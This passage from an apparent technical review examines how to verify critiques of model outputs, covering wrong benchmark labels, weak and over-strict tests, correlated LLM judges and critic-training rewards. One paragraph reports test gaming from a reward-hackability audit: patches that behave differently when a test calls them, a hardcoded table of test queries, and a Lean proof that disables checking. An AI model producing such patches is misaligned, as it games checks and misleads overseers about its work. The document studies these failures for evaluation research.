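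When Klopfenstein and colleagues used this search in place of BIRD's own test database, the measured accuracy of ten text-to-SQL systems fell by 11.3% to 14.2%. Some of the drop was not the systems' fault, because the reference query was often the wrong one. For example, one question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference contains the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, which was presumably meant to exclude both values. SQL treats `'+-'` on its own as false, so the query excludes only `'-'`. On BIRD's database, the reference returned the same birth date as a correct query, so the error did not show. All ten systems wrote queries that differ from the reference.

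A separating database shows that two queries differ but not which one is right. Sometimes neither is wrong, because the question allows both readings. For example, another BIRD question asks how many male patients "underwent testing" in certain years. One query counts examinations and the other counts patients, so they return different results when a patient has had several examinations.

The search also has a size limit, because the general problem is undecidable. If the limit is nine rows per table, no airline can have ten flights, so `> 10` and `>= 10` both return nothing on every database within the limit, and the search reports them as equivalent. With a limit of ten rows, the solver can find a database that distinguishes them, one where an airline has ten flights. For a dispute about a threshold, the limit therefore has to be at least as large as the threshold.

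A property test checks something that must be true of the right answer, which helps when a developer can't easily work out the answer itself. For instance, adding a flight to an airline should never remove that airline from the list. The faulty query passes this test, and it also passes the test that every listed airline has at least ten flights. A more useful property links two questions: every airline must appear either in the list with "at least 10" flights or in the list with "fewer than 10". If a system answers these with `> 10` and `< 10`, an airline with exactly ten flights appears in neither list, so one of the queries must be wrong, though someone still has to read the questions to see which.

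**Comparison with independent solutions.** The ten systems that disagreed with the BIRD reference gave good reason to suspect it, but a majority can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model's most common answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of the problems from the 2024 AIME competition. Training several copies of a model doesn't make them independent. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, five training runs sometimes failed every test on a task because they had all adopted the same wrong convention, although the failures looked like proof that the tests were broken.

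A proof checker such as Lean gives as much certainty as a check can that a proof of a formal statement is valid, but it doesn't establish that the statement matches the question. A developer could prove that the `> 10` query returns exactly the airlines with more than ten flights, and the proof would be correct without showing that the query answers the question. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks with 4,833 findings, ranging from trivially true statements to unprovable ones. Translating questions into formal statements automatically can introduce more errors. One pipeline that did so before attempting a proof had a precision of 84.5%.

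### Tests that accept wrong programs

Unit tests are the usual check for code, but weak ones have long misled researchers. *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models* (2021) gives the example of GenProg, an early program-repair tool. Its developers reported fixes for 55 bugs, but only two of the patches were correct under stricter testing.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* gives a more recent measurement. It uses MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 tests per problem. An untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model generated 16 programs per problem, and 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

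The extra tests can also be wrong. When the model was trained on the original tests, 2,821 of the programs that earned a reward failed the extra tests, and the paper audited all of them. Only 47.6% had real bugs, with an interval of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed because an extra test rejected correct code, used an input that the problem rules out, enforced a convention that isn't in the problem or hit a time limit. The first version of the audit rules had put the share with real bugs at 69%, and it fell each time a reviewer approved another reason to excuse a failure. A developer who assumed the larger test suite was always right would have counted about twice as many buggy programs as there were.

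These weak tests barely affected the trained models, but they can still lead to the wrong decision in a single dispute. The risk also varies by problem. On problems where the initial sampling had found wrong programs that passed, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other problems.

A developer can look for gaps in a test by breaking a correct program on purpose. *Probe to Generate* (2026) makes a small edit to a reference patch that changes what the program does, and keeps the edited version if it still passes every test. For one task from the web framework Django, the tests checked the output of a function called `escape()` but never ran `urlize()`, which uses it, so a patch could break `urlize()` and still pass. The airline test catches an edit of this kind, because it fails if someone changes `>=` back to `>` in the corrected query.

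Deliberate attacks reveal more gaps in tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 in each of three runs. One patch behaved differently only when it detected that a test had called it. In another benchmark, a patch meant to rewrite search queries consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. A third benchmark accepted a Lean proof that switched off part of Lean's checking.

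These rates describe what an attacker can do, and some of the patches may be valid alternatives to the reference. Wrong passes are rarer when no one is trying to exploit the tests. Among 873 patches in a public training set that had passed their tests but didn't match the reference fix, a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. The attack rates become more relevant when a developer uses correction scores as a reward, because training then favours any correction that passes, including one that exploits the test.

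### Tests that reject right programs

A test that is too strict marks the sound critique wrong again, and the result looks like objective evidence against it. Tests written by language models are prone to being too strict. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches it had found, then ran each test on the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers adopted. Of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Some had a wrong import path or repeated an argument, and one required the opposite of the function's documented behaviour.

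The tests covered only 11 tasks from two projects, and stronger models may do better. But Rajan cites a study with a similar result, in which only 9.2% of model-written test suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

A test must also fail on the wrong patch it is meant to block, not just pass on the reference patch. Rajan used a model judge to predict whether each test would block the wrong patch it targeted, then ran the tests to check. Among the cases where the judge predicted that the test would work, 61 could be decided by execution, and the judge was right in 31. In the other 30, the test either failed on the reference patch or passed on both patches. In one version of the experiment, the judge rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

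Later versions of Rajan's method keep a test only if it passes on the reference patch and fails on the wrong one. This produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training set. The rule is good when the reference is right, but when the reference is in dispute, it makes the check depend on the suspect label again. The three-airline test fails on Spider's reference query, so this rule would discard the one test that exposes the error. The developer needs to try the test on outputs whose status nobody disputes, such as queries for a similar question whose reference has been checked by hand.

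People write over-strict tests too. OpenAI reviewed 138 disputed tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that 35.5% had tests that enforce details of one implementation and 18.8% had tests for features that the task description doesn't mention. One task is to make a class-diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution with a different function name fails before any test runs. Another task describes one fault in a number-theory function, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three.

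A model can pass such tests if it remembers the original fix. OpenAI describes a Django task whose tests require a parameter named `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Passing that task is evidence of memory as much as of skill, and a critique that suggested an equally good design without `edit_only` would have led to a failure.

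Strengthening a weak test can make it too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that added tests to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, partly by consulting the reference patches. Inspection showed that 53 tasks had new tests tied to the behaviour of a particular reference patch. The project revised or removed these tests, and the remaining tests then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. Anyone who strengthens a test should measure how many right outputs it still accepts, as well as how many more wrong ones it catches.

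### How much a pass is worth

A developer can work out how far a test result should change the credibility of a critique. Suppose that critiques which contradict their label in this dataset turn out to be right 30% of the time, and that the test passes 95% of right corrections and 15% of wrong ones. To keep the sum simple, assume that a right critique leads to a right correction and a wrong critique to a wrong one. After one pass, the probability that the critique is right is

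$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.285}{0.390} \approx 0.73$$

If the correction also passes a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests err independently, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.731 \times 0.95}{0.731 \times 0.95 + 0.269 \times 0.15} \approx 0.95$$

How much a second test helps depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of the first's. If it makes the same errors, it was bound to pass once the first had, so the probability stays at 0.73. In an intermediate case, the second test repeats the first one's result half the time and otherwise errs independently.

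| Result of the second test, after one pass | Probability that the critique is right |
|---|---|
| Passes, independent errors | 0.95 |
| Passes, repeats the first result half the time | 0.82 |
| Passes, same errors | 0.73 |
| Fails, independent errors | 0.14 |

How strongly a pass supports a correction depends mostly on how often the test accepts wrong corrections, and how strongly a failure counts against it depends mostly on how often the test rejects right ones. The next table starts from 0.3 again and uses one test.

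| Right corrections that pass | Wrong corrections that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 15% | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 38% | 15% | 0.52 | 0.24 |

The last row is for a developer who relies on a single unchecked test from a writer like the one in Rajan's experiment, where only 38% of tests accepted the reference patch. The 15% is carried over for comparison. A failure on such a test lowers the probability only from 0.30 to 0.24, so it is very weak evidence against the critique.

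To estimate the two rates, a developer needs a set of outputs already known to be right or wrong. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) used programming problems with about 25 machine-generated tests each. They kept only tests that accepted more than 90% of the right programs and rejected more than 90% of the wrong ones in a pool of submissions with known verdicts. If both rates are exactly 90%, one pass raises the probability that a program is right from 0.3 to 0.79.

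A test that rejects all 20 known wrong outputs in a small pool could still accept about 14% of wrong outputs in general, at 95% confidence. The 15.3% from MBPP is the share of passing programs that failed a stronger test. It is easy to confuse with the 15% in this example, but the calculation needs the share of wrong programs that pass.

A run can also go wrong without any sign of it. Rajan's script once dropped the parts of patches that didn't fit and ran the tests anyway. Before counting a result, a developer should confirm that the program under test contains the whole patch.

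### Checks that share their errors

Developers often ask several language models to judge a correction and treat their agreement as strong evidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much agreement is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair, the most common answer from 100 people served as the label. If $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is

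$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / 4.13). Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6 (1 / 0.391).

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs; if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. More complex ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

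People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers that most of the 100 annotators did not choose. Kohli found that item difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only a small part of the gap. A test on pairs of chatbot answers also gave about two effective votes.

Varying the prompt is a poor way to get a second opinion. *SynthAVE* used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product data, which amounted to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, so a mixed panel can be worth having, but the 21 combinations shouldn't count as 21 independent tests in the credibility calculation.

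Asking the same judge repeatedly may add even less. In one version of Rajan's experiment, the judge voted three times on each test, and 8 of the 15 verdicts that could be checked by running the code were right. With a single vote, 9 of 11 were right. The samples are too small to show that extra votes did harm, but they show no sign of a benefit. If one model judge has already approved a correction, running the code is likely to add more than asking a second judge, because a judge and a code run are less likely to be wrong in the same way than two judges are.

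In SCRIT, Tang and colleagues used the same model to write corrections, approve them, and decide whether each original solution reached the recorded answer. This is an extreme case of shared errors, because a model that misunderstands a concept can make the same mistake when writing a correction and when checking it.

The check rejects about half of the critiques. The pass rate fell from 91.7% for problems with one answer to 15.5% for problems with seven. The check also removes one recognisable kind of bad critique, in which the model approves every step and then rejects the final answer because it doesn't match the reference. But the pass rate alone can't show how many wrong corrections got through. If the model approves 95% of its right corrections and 60% of its wrong ones, a pass raises the probability that a correction is right from 0.3 to only 0.40.

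Tang and colleagues could measure those two rates by having people check a few hundred of the corrections. For many mathematics problems, they could also replace the model's approval with a calculation, such as substituting the final answer into the original equation or counting the small cases with a short program.

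## Whether a passed correction shows that the critique was sound

A good test can show that a corrected output works, but not that the critique made it work. The generator may have found the answer without help. A correction can also fail after a sound critique if the generator can't do what the critique recommends.

### Four ways the inference fails

| What happened | Misleading result | Control |
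|---|---|---|
| The generator ignored the critique and solved the problem itself | Pass | Revise without a critique |
| The critique named the wrong fault but prompted a fresh attempt that worked | Pass | Revise with a critique of another problem |
| The critique was right but the generator couldn't carry it out | Failure | Apply only the change that the critique names |
| The original was already right | Pass | Test whether the original fails exactly where the critique says |

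The three-airline test in the airline dispute already covers the last two controls without a generator. Changing only `>` to `>=` gave a query that passed, and the original failed only on the airline with ten flights, which is the fault the critique describes. A critique that blames the join fails both controls, because changing the join leaves `> 10` in place and still omits the same airline, and the original query counts every airline's flights correctly.

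Testing the original also catches critiques that reject correct work. Suppose the original query correctly uses `>= 10`, but a critique marks this as an error and recommends `> 9`. The two conditions are equivalent for whole numbers, so the revision passes and correction scoring rewards a mistaken critique. Running the same test on the original reveals the mistake, because the original passes too.

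Needless changes can also make results worse. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), an agent's pass rate on simple database tasks rose by five to seven percentage points when the researchers switched its critic off. The critic had flagged edge cases such as empty results, and the defensive rewrites that followed introduced errors. With only 100 tasks, a difference of that size could be chance.

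Applying only the named change is harder when a critique leaves the generator to work out most of the correction, as with "this proof needs a different induction hypothesis". A failed revision may then reflect the generator's limits more than a flaw in the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* gave identical critiques of written work to smaller and larger models. The larger models followed the advice more closely and improved the text more. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes models that resist feedback for reasons its experiments could not identify, and different sampling strategies helped only modestly. Before counting a failure against a critique of this kind, a developer should try a stronger generator. But a stronger generator is also more likely to succeed without the critique, so a pass is weaker evidence that the critique was sound.

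### Measuring the uplift

The simplest way to allow for this is to subtract the pass rate of revisions made without a critique, as *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) does:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{pass rate with the critique} - \text{pass rate without it}$$

Both sets of revisions should start from the same original and use the same generator. Suppose that 6 of 8 revisions pass with the critique and 4 of 8 pass without it. The apparent uplift is 75% − 50% = 25 points, with an approximate 95% interval of

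$$0.25 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{8}} \approx 0.25 \pm 0.46$$

The true effect could therefore be anything from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 71. If the critique made no difference and the ten passes fell at random among the 16 revisions, six or more would be among the revisions made with the critique about 30% of the time. A developer needs nearly 60 revisions with the critique and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 25 points. Larger effects can be detected with far fewer. If 7 of 8 revisions passed with the critique and 1 of 8 without it, a split at least that favourable would happen by chance only 0.5% of the time.

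Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, ran this control on 2,000 answers. Gemini 3 Flash inserted one fault into each answer, for example by changing `is_admin == True` to `is_admin == False`, and wrote feedback about it. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each answer with and without the feedback. A judge that was given a description of the fault decided whether each revision had fixed it.

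The results show that a single passed correction can be weak evidence that the critique was sound. The last column below assumes that a critique has a 30% chance of being right before the test, as in the earlier credibility calculation, that the test makes no errors, and that an unsound critique has the same effect as no critique.

| Revising model | Faults fixed without feedback | Faults fixed with feedback | Probability that the critique is right after one pass |
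|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 0.44 |

A pass by the stronger model hardly changes the probability that the critique was sound, because that model usually fixes the fault even without a sound critique. The earlier calculation gave 0.73 after one pass, even with an imperfect test, because it assumed that a wrong critique always leads to a wrong correction. A developer can learn more from a weaker generator, as long as it can carry out the change. These figures are averages over many problems, so a developer settling one dispute should run the control on the disputed question.

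Asking a language model which revision is better is a poor substitute for a test. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the fault only with feedback. When a stronger Gemini model compared the revisions made with and without feedback, it preferred the fixed one 54.6% of the time. For Qwen3-8B's revisions, the figure was 80.9%. A judge may overlook the same faults that a strong model can't find alone.

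### Fresh attempts and placebo critiques

Another control could discard the original and have the generator start again, with the same number of attempts. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that repair did not always beat this baseline. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), repair matched or beat fresh attempts for three stronger models but not for one with 8 billion parameters. This comparison helps a developer decide how to allocate computation, but one experiment shows that a fresh attempt can do better than a repair based on a sound critique.

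İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested small coding models on 290 model-problem pairs in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each model got four more attempts under each of several conditions. One condition was a placebo that replaced the facts from the failed tests with generic bullet points. The counts below are calculated from the differences that İşcan reports.

| What the model saw besides the problem | Combinations solved, out of 290 |
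|---|---|
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts from the tests | 26 |
| Nothing, so it started again | 26 |

The facts more than doubled the placebo's result but only matched that of a fresh start, apparently because seeing a failed program made the next attempt worse. Comparing the facts only with fresh attempts would therefore have made them look useless. The placebo is the better comparison for testing whether a critique's content matters. A critique of another problem is a good placebo because it has the length and tone of a real critique but no relevant content.

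İşcan's result changed direction in a small, separate sample. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) reports a follow-up on 40 hard combinations, in which prompts built from learned error patterns solved 10 and their placebo solved 12. The sample is too small to show that the two are equally good. The follow-up proposes the sensible rule of crediting the content only if it beats both the baseline without it and a matched placebo.

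The value of detail also depends on the task. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 up to 15 attempts at each problem, with a reliable program checking the answers. On graph colouring, GPT-4 solved 37% of problems when the program identified the first error, 38% when it reported only that the answer was wrong and 40% when GPT-4 started again each time. On a block-stacking task, the corresponding figures were 87%, 60% and 68%. These results come from an older model, but they are a good reason to run the control on each kind of task.

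### Critics trained only on the revised answer

If a developer uses passed corrections as the only reward, training can reward the critic for wrong judgements. The critic still earns the reward after approving a wrong answer if the generator fixes it anyway, or after rejecting a right answer if the generator ignores the rejection.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried three such rewards on primary-school mathematics. The first was whether the revised answer was right, and the second was the change in correctness from the initial answer to the revised one. For any initial answer, these differ only by a constant, so it makes sense that they had similar effects. Both made the critic cautious, so that revisions broke fewer right answers but repaired few wrong ones. The third gave 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one. It led to more repairs but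 did not effectively reduce how often revisions broke right answers. With each reward, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other.

Xu and colleagues found something similar in *ReCrit*. When the reward depended only on the final answer, criticism corrected 3.89% of answers and made 3.72% wrong. Scoring the four before-and-after outcomes separately raised the first figure to 7.54% and lowered the second to 3.33%.

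Critique-RL's remedy has two stages. The first is plain verdict matching. In the second, the reward is

$$R = r_{\text{revised}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{verdict}}$$

where $r_{\text{revised}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is right and $r_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label. A penalty also keeps the critic close to its first-stage version. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems (MATH) and primary-school problems (GSM8K).

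| Critic | MATH, revised answers right | MATH, verdicts right | GSM8K, revised answers right | GSM8K, verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answers only) | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – |
| Fine-tuned only | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% |
| Trained on revised answers (CTRL's method) | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Trained in two stages | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% |

Training on revised answers improved verdicts by only about four points over fine-tuning, while the two-stage method improved them by 11 to 18 points. The critiques also seem to have improved, because the two-stage critic still led CTRL's method on MATH, by 63.1% to 57.6%, when a perfect check identified which first answers needed revising. On a third benchmark, AQuA, its lead in revised answers was less than a point.

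The first row gives the accuracy of first answers, not of revisions made without a critique. Some of the rise from 45.7% to 58.4% may therefore come from having a second attempt, so the rise isn't the uplift. This doesn't affect comparisons between the critics.

Wrong labels are a bigger difficulty, because the first stage of Critique-RL is verdict matching and the same answer key is used to check both the original answer and the revised one. Suppose the key for the base-3 subtraction wrongly lists 1212, and the critic reads a solution with the same wrong answer. A sound critique that leads to the correct answer, 1202, receives no reward in the second stage, while an approval that leaves 1212 in place receives a reward of 1.2.

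An independent check of the revised answer would reverse the order, giving the sound critique 1 and the approval 0.2. More generally, the sound critique would earn more on average whenever its revisions pass over 20 percentage points more often than those that follow an approval. In the combined reward described earlier, the approval still earned more because the verdict term of 0.7 is too large for the check to outweigh. The first stage would still teach the wrong verdict, so a developer should leave disputed items out of it.

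### Right verdicts with unsound reasons

A critic may reach accurate verdicts through bad reasoning. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this "spurious correctness" and measure it as the share of right verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. In their example, someone says a presentation went terribly. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points.

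Two judges with nearly the same accuracy can have very different rates of spurious correctness. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B chose the preferred answer 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%, but their rates of spurious correctness were 59.0% and 40.0%. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train the same smaller model. The reward rose in both runs, but the model trained with RRM-32B got worse on other benchmarks, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved.

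Rewarding only the verdict made Qwen3-14B's reasons worse. R-Align gives a reward only when the verdict is right and a second model finds that the reasons match the reference.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Right verdicts on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Rewarded for the verdict and reasons together | 76.3% | 29.2% |

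An 8-billion-parameter model showed no consistent increase under verdict-only training, so the harm isn't universal. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and judged the matches, which probably makes its own score of 5.6% look better than it should. For datasets without written explanations, it wrote each reference after seeing the label, so any wrong label has a reference that supports it.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses explanations from human annotators instead. It splits each explanation into separate reasons and has a language model match them one to one with the judge's reasons. A judge's "rationale consistency" is the average share of the human reasons that it finds. One example task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the preferred answer. o3 found three of the four human reasons, including the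 missing product name and the broken length limit. o3-mini found none, and praised the emoji and the claim "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 25% to 21%. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Vague praise is easier than checking and earns the same reward if the verdict is right.

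*EnGRICH* (2026), a later method for training judges on human critiques, tests the judges' critiques by using them to revise answers, as well as by comparing them with human arguments. Its critiques improved answers more than those of competing methods. However, the baseline was a direct answer, so part of each improvement may come from having a second attempt.

### The multiplied reward when the label is wrong

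To discourage bad reasoning, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies two scores:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The outcome score is the usual reward of 1 for a matching verdict and 0 otherwise. The rationale score is higher when the judge finds more of the human reasons and lists them first. If an annotator gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.42. A right verdict with no matching reasons gets a reward of 0. The outcome score is also necessary because judges rewarded only for their reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

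The multiplied reward raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% and almost eliminated one-sided praise. But even a sound critique gets zero reward whenever its verdict disagrees with the label.

The result depends on how the label went wrong. Suppose an annotator compares the two airline queries and explains the choice, and a close match with that explanation scores 0.8.

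| Critique | Label is right | Annotator misread "at least" | Annotator clicked the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers `>= 10` because "at least 10" includes ten | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 |
| Prefers `>= 10` because it "looks cleaner" | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Prefers `> 10` because "at least 10" excludes ten | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0 × 1 = 0 |

If the annotator misread the question, only a critique that makes the same mistake earns a reward. In a GRPO group of eight with one such critique, that critique gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, whether or not their reasoning is sound.

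If the annotator understood the question but clicked the wrong answer, every critique in the table earns zero and the label has no effect on training. This is an improvement on verdict matching, which would have penalised the sound critique. The multiplied reward also makes such labels easy to find. A critique with a high rationale score and the "wrong" verdict suggests that the annotator's explanation contradicts the recorded choice, so somebody should check that item. This won't find labels where the annotator misread the question, because the explanation and the label then agree.

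### What a pass supports

Suppose a critique of the `> 10` query reads: "This leaves out airlines with exactly ten flights, because `count(*)` skips the first row. Change `>` to `>=`, which also runs faster." The fault is real and the change fixes it, so the critique passes every control in this section. But its explanation is wrong, because `count(*)` doesn't skip a row. If it did, an airline with ten flights would count as nine and `>= 10` would still leave it out. The three-airline test also doesn't measure speed, so passing it doesn't support the claim that `>=` runs faster.

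A pass with good controls is therefore much stronger evidence for the claimed fault and the proposed fix than for every sentence of the argument. To check the explanation, a developer has to test its predictions, for example by running `count(*)` on a table with three rows.

The fault and the fix are enough to overturn the label, which recorded only that the `> 10` query was correct. Training a critic on the text requires more care, because rewarding the whole critique also reinforces the false statement about `count(*)`. Before the critique goes into a fine-tuning set, someone should remove or correct the sentences that the test didn't check.

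## Conflicting labels on tasks that cannot be executed

Developers can't test a biography, a summary or a piece of advice by running it, so the labels for these tasks record people's judgements, which often conflict. Labellers may disagree because someone made a mistake, because the instruction was unclear (as in a question about "busy" airlines), or because their tastes reasonably differ (some prefer short answers). Only the mistakes are noise that a developer should remove. Unclear instructions need rewriting, and both labels are right when tastes differ.

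### How often annotators disagree

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. The researchers left out one annotator who agreed less with the rest. The other five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In 63% of their conflicts, one person called a tie and the other chose a winner. When both chose a winner, they agreed more, averaging 0.68 on a similar scale for two people.

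People also give conflicting labels when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If everyone had a fixed preference and sometimes misclicked at random, they would have to misclick in 20% of judgements to produce this result, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. That rate is high for misclicks, so some people probably had no firm preference.

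*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why annotators disagree, using two datasets with several annotators per pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted every cause they could see, so the percentages in the table overlap. The table leaves out conflicts about refusals, which were common only in MultiPref.

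| Apparent cause of the conflict | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of expertise assumed | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Error in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of these are differences in what people want. But the list has no category for misclicks, so it can't show how common such mistakes are.

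### What voting and averaging do

Voting works well against slips. If three annotators each independently slip 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. With five annotators, that falls to 0.9%.

Majority voting works badly when the instruction is unclear. If most annotators misread it, adding more votes makes the wrong label more likely. For example, if 60% misread it, the majority vote is wrong 65% of the time with three annotators and 85% of the time with 25.

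A written criterion is a better remedy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that labels written by language models improved when what the preference was about was stated explicitly, and that reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave annotators an explicit criterion for each comparison and reached an alpha of 0.70. But its researchers had dropped 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because annotators could not agree, so the clearer instructions may explain only part of the agreement.

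When people reasonably disagree, majority voting removes the minority's preference from the labels. If 60% of users prefer short answers, a large panel will label the short answer as better nearly every time, and the reward model will learn a near-unanimous preference. Training on every individual label, which amounts to averaging, keeps the preference at 0.6, but a model trained to maximise the score will still give everybody the short answer. Reversed labels also shrink the gap between two answers' scores, just as disagreement does. A learned preference of 0.6 could therefore mean that 60% of people prefer the short answer, or that 90% do and 37.5% of the labels are reversed.

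Averaging expert ratings has a similar problem. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental-health experts judged the safety of AI responses differently because they held different clinical philosophies. If one expert gives a response 1 out of 5 on principle and another gives it 5, the average of 3 represents neither view.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested what reward models learn from such data. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined ratings separated two answers by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, by 1.22 when they disagreed and by 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The researchers then trained a model to predict a spread as well as an average for each answer. On MultiPref, this model ranked pairs that annotators disagreed on (contested pairs) as more divisive than uncontested ones about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for an ordinary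 reward model and 50% for guessing. It predicted preferences just as accurately. This is an improvement, but 62% is too low for a developer to rely on the model to find contested pairs.

Another option is to stop asking people to choose a single best answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. One of the paper's examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to two of the three people who judged them, so choosing one winner would have discarded at least one acceptable answer. This is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it seems, because people accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce about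 the same result (80%). It does show that people often accept several answers when they are allowed to.

### Removing noise without removing people

Developers often deal with slips by dropping inconsistent annotators, but this can change the majority's verdict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is not yet known whether the filtered labels would train a better reward model.

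Some of the inconsistency is noise. One annotator in another dataset rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. However, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any consistency test, even if the developer meant "supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend dropping or downweighting answers with no preference behind them, redesigning questions that produce unstable answers, fixing faulty instructions, and keeping genuine preferences even when they conflict.

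A developer could first ask both annotators to judge the disputed pair again a few days later. If one of them changes their label, the first label may have been a slip, although the annotator could also have only a weak preference. If neither changes their label, the developer can ask what criterion each used, write down the intended one and ask them to judge the pair again. If they still disagree, the disagreement is probably reasonable, and the dataset should keep both labels.

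### Checking one claim against an outside source

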